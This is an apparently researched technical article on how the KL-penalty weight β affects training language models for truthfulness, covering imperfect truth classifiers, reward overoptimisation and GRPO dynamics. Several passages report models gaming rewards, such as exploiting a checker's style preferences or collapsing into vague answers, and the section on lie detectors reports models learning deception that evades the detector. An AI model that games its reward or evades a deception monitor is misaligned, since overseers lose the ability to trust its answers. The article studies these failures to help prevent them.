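Binary RAR produced the lowest hallucination rates. It also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's rate from 66.2% to 37.7% for long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% for short ones, while that model's average ability score went from 58.7 to 58.2. Training on a language model's judgement of general quality made long answers less accurate, which fits the researchers' observation that this judge gave more weight to detail. Correcting a factual error in one example raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

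The rise in average ability from 61.6 to 62.2 probably isn't a real improvement. Most of it comes from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, on which the larger model gained 4.0 points but the smaller model lost 2.4. The larger model also scored 0.8 to 2.0 points lower on all three tests of instruction following. General ability seems to have stayed about the same, with perhaps a small loss in following instructions.

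### Where the false claims went

In biographies, training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly everything it dropped was false or unsupported. Its answers to AlpacaEval prompts also became shorter, yet its win rate without the length correction only fell from 59.4% to 59.3%.

On short questions, the model instead abstained, declining to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions after training. On PopQA, false answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. In net terms, about 95% of the new abstentions replaced false answers. If the model had chosen at random which answers to give up, the figure would have been about 78%. On GPQA, the two figures are 82% and about 50%, so the model was picking out questions it was likely to get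 wrong.

The model kept its underlying knowledge. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. This matters for fidelity because a model can change how often it answers without changing which answer it would give.

The hallucination rate for long answers was still 37.5% after training, but FActScore is stricter than the reward about claims that no document mentions. Some of the claims still counted as hallucinations may be true but undocumented, and others may be false but not covered by the saved web pages.

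### Why a yes/no reward did less damage

Training on the share of supported claims lowered hallucination in long answers almost as much as Binary RAR did, but it reduced the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. The answers became more general and less informative, even though the researchers had halved this run to 1,000 steps to limit the damage.

The formula for the target distribution suggests that this happens because a graded reward can strongly favor one answer over another even when their scores differ only slightly. If the documents support 95% of the claims in one answer and 90% in another, the target multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by exp(0.05/β), which is e⁵⁰ at β = 0.001. A slight advantage in score is therefore enough for vague answers to dominate. A yes/no reward gives vague answers no such advantage over detailed ones that the classifier also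 accepts. Chen, Asai and colleagues present this as a theoretical reason why their method preserves other abilities.

The argument applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. Even that policy may give shorter answers, because long answers have more chances to contain an error. The argument also gives no guarantee for prompts where the reference model almost never gives an acceptable detailed answer.

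Three variations on the reward helped to show which part of the design mattered:

- Turning the share of supported claims into a yes/no reward, with a threshold of 50%, still lowered general quality. A yes/no reward was therefore not enough by itself.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led the model to add correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the same checker for a score from 0 to 10, instead of a yes/no verdict, allowed the model to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

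These results favour judging the whole answer, without partial credit. However, the rewards have different scales, so using the same β would not weight them equally against drift.

### What happened when β was too low

The researchers also varied β while keeping the Binary RAR reward. At β = 0.001, the model gave very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval score. At β = 0.003, the answers kept their detail and hallucination still fell. The model in this comparison was probably the smaller one, whose final setting was 0.003. The larger model, trained at 0.001, lost less than a point on AlpacaEval.

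These two runs differ in how strongly the penalty opposes a change of style as the model moves toward its target. The share of false answers in the targets can't explain the difference between the runs, since both targets contain practically no rejected answers.

As an invented example, suppose a model can learn to answer a prompt in two ways. Detailed answers are acceptable 90% of the time and have a drift of 5 nats, while very short answers are always acceptable and have a drift of 50 nats. Switching to short answers raises the average reward by 0.10 but adds 45 nats of drift. The penalty for that extra drift is 0.045 at β = 0.001, which is less than the gain in reward, and 0.135 at β = 0.003, which is more. Tripling a very small β can therefore change what a model learns.

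β was not the only safeguard, because the researchers also stopped a run if any ability score fell by more than 10%. They then reported ability on the same tests, so the stable scores partly reflect the stopping rule. The rule also can't have constrained every reported model equally, because the one trained on the share of supported claims had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. A stronger test of fidelity would use abilities that played no part in deciding when to stop.

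### Why the same β means different things

A value such as 0.001 is hard to interpret without the rest of the training recipe. The table shows what β = 0.5 would do in the example above under several conventions, assuming training follows the gradient of reverse KL exactly and runs until it converges.

| Convention | True answers at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0, drift summed over the answer | 83% |
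| Reward of 1 or −1 | 97% |
| Reward scaled to a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs | 98% |
| Reward divided by the standard deviation in each group of eight outputs | 99% |
| Drift averaged over the tokens of a 200-token answer | practically 100% |

A reward of 1 or −1 doubles the reward gap between true and false answers, which has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues used the convention in the third row. They scaled their learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over outputs from the original model, so their β is measured in standard deviations of reward. In the example, this scaling also roughly doubles the gap.

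GRPO recalculates the standard deviation for every group, so the effective weight of the penalty changes during training. When 40% of outputs are true, a β of 0.5 acts like one of about 0.24, as in the earlier calculation. When 95% are true, the standard deviation is only 0.22 and the same β acts like one of about 0.11, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the reward as the model improves. Some methods avoid this dependence on the group. For example, Lite PPO, one of the training recipes in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch.

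Answer length can also change the effect of β. If a program averages drift over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, and weighs the average against a reward for the whole answer, the penalty on a 200-token answer is 1/200 as large. A β of 0.5 then has the same effect as a β of 0.0025 with summed drift.

GRPO's original formula avoids this problem by dividing both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the answer. But it gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a 50-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 200-token answer. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the batch, which gives longer answers more weight. Both methods leave the ratio of reward to penalty within a single answer unchanged, but either can change which policy a run approaches when the answers differ in length.

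Many runs end before reaching their target, so the size and number of training steps also affect how close the model stays to the original. Hugging Face lists β = 0.001 both for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and for a configuration based on a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 0.0000003 for the first and 0.00004 for the second, more than a hundred times higher. The same β probably would not leave the two models equally close to their starting points.

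Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts. A comparison of truth rewards is therefore more informative if it reports each model's drift, summed over whole answers on a stated set of prompts, rather than β alone.

### Ways of choosing β

The simplest method is a sweep, in which the developer trains models at several values of β and measures the truthfulness and other abilities of each. Shah and colleagues used values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 in their mathematics experiments. Spacing the values by a constant factor, as these roughly are, makes sense because the log-odds rule depends on 1/β. Equal steps from 0.001 to 0.01 would put most of the runs near the upper end.

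A sweep can take a lot of compute, but a developer can estimate some of its results beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues tested their method with a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the highest reward attainable at each level of drift by sampling from the original model, then compared this limit with what PPO achieved. With a yes/no truth reward, the same calculation needs only the share of the reference model's outputs that the classifier accepts for each prompt. The log-odds rule converts that share into the best possible share at every β. If training falls well short of this limit, the optimisation itself may be the problem, and lowering β may not fix it.

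Another option is to choose the amount of drift and adjust β automatically. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments to make runs comparable. After each update t, their controller compared the measured drift with a target and changed β as follows:

e = (drift − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ·(1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 8 nats and a measured drift of 12, the relative error is 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At a drift of 8.4 nats, β rises by 0.5%. If drift is below the target, β falls and the policy has more freedom. β can change by at most 2% per update, so a single noisy measurement has little effect, and doubling β takes at least 35 updates. Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β to the original version of PPO, which had a variant that doubled or halved β when drift was too far from its target.

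With a yes/no truth reward, it is easy to set the controller's drift target too high. In the example above, a policy can eliminate every false answer with a drift of 0.92 nats. If the developer sets the target to 8 nats, as in one of the sentiment experiments, β will keep falling while the policy's drift is below that level. At 2% per update, β would fall to about two billionths of its original value after 1,000 updates. The policy could then reach 8 nats only through changes that do not make it more truthful. The sentiment reward had less of this problem because it was a log-odds score with no fixed maximum, so further drift could still raise it.

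The ceiling on drift from the reference model under a truth reward is the average of ln(1/q) over prompts, where q is the reference model's chance of producing an accepted output. The average excludes prompts with no accepted outputs, because their rewards are all equal and so don't change the policy. A sensible drift target would be below this average. It still wouldn't specify which outputs should change, so two models with the same drift could differ in truthfulness.

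According to Lambert, developers have since largely returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, once included an adaptive controller but removed it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, another open training library, uses a constant β of 0.05.

### Whether current recipes still penalise drift

Hugging Face lists β = 0.001 for two reasoning-model recipes from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and β = 0 for four others from that year, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and Lite PPO. An example in Qwen's documentation also uses 0.001 to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO. These recipes mostly reward correct answers to mathematics or coding problems, which a program can check against an answer key or a set of tests.

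Training for agents, models that use tools over many turns, has moved further away from the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. His group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

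One reason for the change is that developers must control another kind of drift when training agents. They often use one program to generate outputs and another to update the model. Even with the same weights, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities. The policy may also have changed since the outputs were generated. Over many turns, these discrepancies can destabilise training. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs. This limits the distance between the policy that generated the outputs and the policy being trained on them, but does not directly limit the distance from the original model.

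The older penalty may still help with the same problem. Shah and colleagues studied asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating outputs with an older copy of the policy while others update it. They trained one Qwen model on mathematics and another on general reasoning, and found that a KL penalty could stabilise learning from these outdated outputs. This is consistent with the TMax result, where the penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward somewhat. Whether the added stability is worth the lower reward depends on how unstable training is without the penalty.

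The move away from the penalty is only weak evidence that training for truth can do without it. Lambert attributes the penalty's smaller role partly to the kind of reward, since rewards that a program can verify are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. A truth classifier falls between these in how easily it can be exploited. It can check answers against documents, but it is usually a language model itself, and short or vague answers can score well, like the uninformative ones Chen, Asai and colleagues observed at their lower β. Most factual questions also need only one turn, so the instability that led developers of agents to other safeguards should matter less.

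Researchers training models for truthfulness have generally kept some penalty for moving away from the original model, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did with their document checker and Prasad and colleagues did with their probes. A developer who sets β to zero would need another way to protect detail, relevance and style, such as rewarding them directly or stopping training when they begin to decline.

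## When the classifier is wrong

A truth classifier rejects some true outputs and accepts some false ones, and training raises the probability of whatever it accepts. Developers use the drift penalty partly as protection against these errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this its main purpose when the reward is learned from human feedback. The argument has four premises:

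1. Among the outputs the reference model typically produces, the classifier accepts true ones more often than false ones.
2. False outputs that the classifier accepts are a small share of what the reference model produces.
3. Making a rare output common takes a lot of drift.
4. No output earns enough reward to make up for that drift.

If these premises hold, a policy that stays near the reference model earns most of its reward from outputs that really are true. The premise about drift is a mathematical fact, but the others depend on the classifier and the reference model, and any of those can fail.

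### Conditioning on acceptance

Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time, and the classifier accepts 95% of true outputs and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 38 that are true and 6 that are false. Conditioning the reference model on acceptance therefore gives a policy that is right 38 times out of 44, or 86% of the time.

Without a penalty, all 44 accepted outputs earn the same reward. Training could therefore settle on a policy that gives only the accepted falsehoods, which earns a perfect reward without ever being right. Such a policy has a drift of at least 2.8 nats, compared with 0.8 for the conditioned reference model. The extra drift lowers its score by 0.2 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.002 at β = 0.001. A very weak penalty therefore gives little protection in practice, even though the target distribution under that penalty is also about 86% true.

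That figure assumes that the classifier always gives the same verdict on a given output. A checker that relies on an outdated web page, for example, makes the same mistake every time. If the classifier instead erred at random each time it scored an output, a true output would receive an average reward of 0.95 and a false one 0.10. The difference is 0.85, so the log-odds of a true output would rise by 0.85/β. The table shows how often the target distribution produces a true output in each case.

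| β | No errors | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 99.0% | 98% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.97% | 86% |

Random errors weaken the reward, but lowering β can make up for this. With fixed errors, no value of β can multiply the odds of a true output by more than the ratio of the classifier's acceptance rates for true and false outputs, which is 9.5 here.

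### Random errors and the direction of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies random classifier errors in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO. In this model, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the classifier accepts true outputs at a higher rate than false ones. If it does, accuracy rises, though more slowly when the two rates are closer. If it accepts false outputs at a higher rate, accuracy falls.

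They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems without a drift penalty and randomly flipping some of the checker's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. This rose to 20.8% after training with correct verdicts and to 13.4% with a gap of zero. With a gap of −0.1, it fell to 0.16%. With a gap of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% if all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% if they were all false acceptances, so accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

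In the mathematical model, a drift penalty creates a stable point where the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. If the classifier is misleading, the policy at that point is still less accurate than the reference model, although the penalty limits the loss of accuracy.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. In the example above, subtracting 0.10 from every reward and dividing by 0.85 brings the averages back to 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two corrections for GRPO, and both improved reasoning with artificial and real classifier errors. However, rescaling the reward does not correct a fixed error, because an accepted falsehood still earns as much as an accepted truth.

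Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of a classifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, although with a KL penalty they can also lower final accuracy, as they do in the table. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stop progress or make accuracy collapse. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the findings may not fully apply to factual claims.

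### When the reference model favours the blind spots

The 86% figure also depends on the reference model being right fairly often. On a harder question, where it is right 1% of the time, the same classifier would accept 95 true outputs and 990 false ones out of 10,000. The conditioned model would then be right 9% of the time, which is better than 1%, but most of the outputs that training reinforces would be false.

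The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the reference model. Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time and otherwise repeats a popular misconception that also appears in the classifier's documents. If the classifier accepts the misconception every time and the true answer 95% of the time, conditioning lowers accuracy from 40% to 39%. The drift is only 0.02 nats because the reference model already gives the false answer so often, so the penalty preserves the misconception.

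Language models used as judges are likely to share some misconceptions with the policy, since they learn from much of the same text. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran a controlled test of how much the starting model matters. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer, and built deliberate errors into the checker. In one set of runs with OLMo3-7B, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen three-token phrase, even if the answer was wrong. They repeated this with many phrases and compared the results by how common each phrase was before training and whether outputs containing it were more accurate than average.

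| The phrase before training | Outputs with the phrase | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Less accurate | Accuracy collapsed |
| Common | More accurate | Accuracy rose, then levelled off too low |
| Rare | Less accurate | The phrase became rarer and did little harm |
| Rare | More accurate | The phrase spread, and accuracy levelled off too low |

These results support the premise that blind spots must be rare in the reference model, but even a rare blind spot can still spread if it tends to appear in good answers. The researchers used DAPO, which normally has no drift penalty, so the experiment shows the influence of the starting model rather than of β.

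The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any wrong answer within a certain distance of the right one. When it accepted only the overestimates or only the underestimates, it let through half the range of errors, but final accuracy was worse. The researchers suspect that one-sided errors push the model steadily in one direction.

An error rate measured before training can also become outdated as the policy changes. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. That study did not involve training against the judge, but it suggests that developers should recheck a truth classifier on the policy's own outputs during training.

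### Scores with no upper limit

The premise that no output earns enough reward to justify its drift can fail if the score has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. They consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a familiar example.

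Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily little drift. Such a policy occasionally produces outputs whose reward is far too high and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, the policy is no better than the reference model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

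Suppose the probability that the classifier's error on an output exceeds t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that raises this frequency to once in a thousand gains more than one point of average reward, with a drift of about 0.013 nats from the original model. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to once in a million outputs also gains more than one point, but with a drift of only 0.00003 nats. As the threshold rises, the drift needed for the same gain approaches zero. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, gaining one point this way would require about 1 nat of drift at either threshold.

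The formula for the target distribution leads to the same conclusion. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum, and the target distribution does not exist.

This result does not apply to a truth score between 0 and 1, because the average score can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the average score can rise for a given drift. At 0.013 nats, it can rise by at most 0.08. This protection requires a bound on each output's score, because limiting only the average reward would still allow extreme scores. A developer who used the classifier's raw log-odds as the reward would therefore lose the protection.

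A bounded score has a drawback when some errors matter more than others. With a yes/no reward, a fatal mistake about a drug dose gets the same penalty as a wrong birth year. A bounded score also leaves the fixed errors in the earlier example unchanged.

The theory is much more favourable if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best of these 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward for about 13 nats of drift. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone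 can't explain why training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does.

### How much optimisation a classifier can support

An earlier study gives a reason to doubt independence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true one. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised policies against those. As the policies drifted further from the original model, the true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They called this overoptimisation.

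With d as the square root of the drift, the true score in reinforcement learning closely followed the formula

R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, since the true score at a given drift was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

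Kwa and colleagues think the true score fell because the reward model's errors were related to quality. Outputs that a reward model overrates may have features that people dislike, so favoring those outputs would lower quality.

A yes/no truth reward can produce a similar rise and fall, because the classifier works better on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts are like the earlier example with fixed errors. On the other half, the reference model is also right 40% of the time, but the classifier uses outdated documents. It rejects every true answer and accepts only one false answer, which the reference model gives once in a thousand outputs. Averaged over both halves, the target distribution is 57% true at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.2 and 44% at β = 0.1. A moderate β removes many of the ordinary falsehoods while keeping the rare one rare. The drop at β = 0.1 is a reason to avoid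 a very low β apart from its effects on style, such as the very short answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw when they lowered β.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the 2022 results, finding overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula above also fitted these results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

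Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the permitted drift should depend on the amount of data used to train the reward model. Their theory assumes that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution. The largest possible gain then grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the permitted drift in nats and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds the logarithm of M, more drift brings a risk of overoptimisation without raising the possible gain. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. By this rule, 300,000 comparisons support about 13 nats of drift at most, and doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. A yes/no truth score does not follow a normal distribution, so these figures don't apply directly to truth training. But a truth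 classifier trained on a small set of human labels probably supports only a limited amount of drift too.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests how β affects honesty when a classifier misses some lies. The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the background information. In one example, an executive asks a company's AI assistant about a rumoured problem that the assistant's records confirm.

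The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a probe on the original model's activations, and then applied it to the rest. Undetected lies received a reward of 2, truthful responses 1 and detected lies −1. These rewards represented raters who prefer the deceptive response unless the detector exposes it. The researchers converted the rewards into preferences between the paired responses and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those preferences with DPO, or with GRPO and a reward model fitted to the same preferences. They used GPT-4o to assess how often the trained models were deceptive.

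| Method | Share of lies the detector caught | Effect of β on deception |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | About 70% | Near 90% deceptive at β below 0.05, falling towards zero as β rose |
| GRPO | About 90% | Much weaker effect |
| DPO | About 90% | No significant difference, with under 10% deceptive throughout |

With a detector that catches 70% of lies, a model that lied indiscriminately would earn −0.1 on average, well below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. Deception therefore earned more than honesty only if the policy produced mostly lies that the detector missed. A strong drift penalty kept GRPO from changing the policy that much. When the detector caught 90% of lies, the training data contained few undetected ones, probably too few for the reward model to learn to recognise them. Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's lower rates of deception to its use of responses collected beforehand, which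 prevents the policy from trying new responses and learning which earn a high reward.

This experiment differs from ordinary truth training because the reward favoured undetected lies over the truth. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the ratio of undetected lies to truthful responses in the target distribution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reward is instead 1 for anything the classifier accepts and 0 for everything else, the ratio of accepted falsehoods to accepted truths stays the same at every positive β. The 90% deception rate is therefore not a forecast for a model trained only on a truth reward.

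The result is more relevant when developers combine a truth reward with other rewards. If raters also reward answers for being detailed or pleasing, a false answer that the classifier accepts can get a higher reward than a true one, much as it did under Cundy and Gleave's reward. At a low β, even a small difference in reward could shift the model towards such falsehoods, as it did towards vague answers under a graded reward.

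The protection in these experiments also depended on an honest reference model. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty for drifting from a trusted reference model, a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, and a separate monitor not used in training. They used a single dataset in which the background information always settled what was true, so the exact thresholds could differ for questions that rely on a model's own knowledge. A 2026 follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found that combining sufficiently strong penalties for drift and detected deception reliably produced honest models in a more realistic coding task.

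## Predictable outputs: confident errors and rare truths

Even with a perfect classifier, a model can keep giving a false answer after training if the reference model gives it almost every time. In most of the examples so far, the reference model was right 40% of the time, so training only had to favour answers the model already gave often. On some questions, a model may give the same false answer 999 times out of 1,000 and the true one once.

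The table shows how much this matters when β is 0.2 and the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. By the log-odds rule, the target distribution multiplies the original model's odds of a true answer by e⁵, or about 148, whatever those odds were. The last two columns describe a policy that always answers truthfully.

| Reference model's probability of a true answer (q) | True answers in the target | Drift if always true (nats) | Penalty for that drift |
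|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 13% | 6.9 | 1.38 |

Moving all the probability onto answers that had a total probability of q under the original model produces a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats, while the average reward can rise by at most 1 − q. With a penalty of 0.2 per nat and q = 0.001, the penalty is at least 1.38 and the gain is at most 0.999, so a policy that always gives true answers scores lower than the original model. The minimum penalty equals the maximum gain when q is about 0.007.

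The penalty protects confident truths in the same way. If the reference model gives a true answer 99.9% of the time and a faulty classifier accepts only the false alternative, the target still gives the true answer 87% of the time. Whether this does more good than harm depends on the reference model's calibration. If the model is well calibrated, only about one in 1,000 of the answers it gives with 99.9% probability is false, so the penalty mostly protects truths.

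Lowering β removes the protection fairly quickly. For the target to be 99% true, β must be about 0.11 at q = 0.01, 0.087 at q = 0.001 and 0.054 at q = 0.000001. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained their models with β at 0.001 and 0.003, so the target was probably not the reason confident errors remained. Training still has to find the true answer, which is often the harder problem.

### A warning from robotics

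A very confident reference model can also make training unstable. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in continuous control, where a policy chooses numbers, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints. Their policies were Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the drift is

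KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

As σ₀ shrinks, the penalty for any difference between the two means becomes extremely large. The penalty's gradient also grows, in proportion to 1/σ₀² for an action at a fixed distance from the reference's mean. At a distance of 0.1, the reference contributes 10 to the gradient when its variance is 0.01 and 100 when its variance is 0.001, before the penalty's weight is applied.

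The researchers confirmed this with a reference whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. They kept those averages fixed and lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001. The penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and learning became unstable or stalled. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

In practice, the trouble came from overconfident references. Neural networks trained to imitate an expert predicted poorly in situations that the expert's demonstrations did not cover, yet had almost no variance there. Setting a minimum variance did not solve this, but using a Gaussian process did. This is a statistical model whose variance rises away from its data. On a door-opening task, references with the same average actions led to success rates of nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance and at most 20% with the neural networks' variances.

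Gradients should not explode in the same way when the outputs are words. If training has raised the probability of a true answer to 50%, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds, controls that probability, the gradient of the KL divergence depends only weakly on q, the reference model's probability of the same answer. The gradient is 1.7 if q is 0.001 and 3.5 if q is one in a million. Making the true answer 1,000 times rarer under the reference model therefore only doubles the pull towards that model, whereas making a Gaussian's variance 1,000 times smaller multiplies the pull by 1,000. The lesson about calibration still applies to language models, because a confidently wrong reference model pulls the policy towards its errors in both settings.

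### How the truth signal disappears

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs to the same prompt. If each output is true with probability q, a group of eight contains both true and false answers with probability 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. This is 99% at q = 0.5, 57% at q = 0.1, 8% at q = 0.01 and 0.8% at q = 0.001. At q = 0.001, a prompt would have to come up about 125 times on average before a group contained the true answer.

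*ExTra* (2026) proves that a uniform group, in which every output gets the same reward, affects training only through the drift penalty. If training on other questions has made the true answer to such a prompt slightly more likely, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the original error and can undo that progress.

GRPO gives a true answer more weight when true answers are rare in its group. A single true answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.29 for each of three. Larger groups also help, since increasing the group from 8 outputs to 64 raises the probability of a mixed group from 8% to 47% at q = 0.01.

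However, the gradient of the reward is small on such prompts, even if training can calculate it exactly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, however low the average reward is. If a single log-odds controls the answer, the gradient of the average reward is q(1 − q), which is 250 times smaller at q = 0.001 than at q = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces this factor to about 16 if the groups are large enough to contain both kinds of answer.

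In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many prompts whose outputs earned low rewards with almost no spread. Reinforcement learning had little effect on these prompts. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem, but a short stage of imitating good outputs did. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after imitation on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them.

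Too much imitation can have the opposite effect. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate solutions to programming problems for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then used GRPO with groups of eight and no drift penalty.

| | 1 pass | 5.8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token before GRPO (nats) | 0.227 | 0.120 |
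| Solved per attempt before GRPO | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| Solved within ten attempts, at the peak of GRPO | 80.6% | 48.1% |

The version that looked better before GRPO ended up worse. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the loss of mixed groups, which contain both successful and failed outputs. With eight outputs per group, most groups are uniform once the success rate falls below 8.3%, and in one run of the longest-trained version, the rate fell to 2%. A DeepSeek model that began with success rates of 35% to 41% showed no reversal. Adding a KL penalty did not fix the problem in the Qwen model.

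The size of the effect is uncertain. The peak scores come from only 40 problems, and in a separate evaluation with more attempts per problem, the scores after GRPO were 59.7% and 55.3%. Still, both studies suggest that before training a model for truthfulness, a developer should check how much its answers vary as well as how accurate they are.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two methods that avoid training on uniform groups. DAPO replaces them with newly sampled groups, while GRESO predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts. Resampling ensures that each update has a training signal, and skipping saves computation, but dropping a prompt because the model always gets it wrong leaves the error uncorrected. RL-ZVP instead trains on uniform groups, using each token's entropy to construct an advantage. This might make a false answer less likely without identifying the true one.

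### True answers that never appear

Some true answers are too rare to appear in a sampled group of any practical size, even though the model contains information that they are correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It also trained a probe on each model's activations to estimate whether an answer was correct.

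For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. In another example, they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, while the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

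Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates. A truth classifier based on the probe could therefore reward many answers that the policy never samples.

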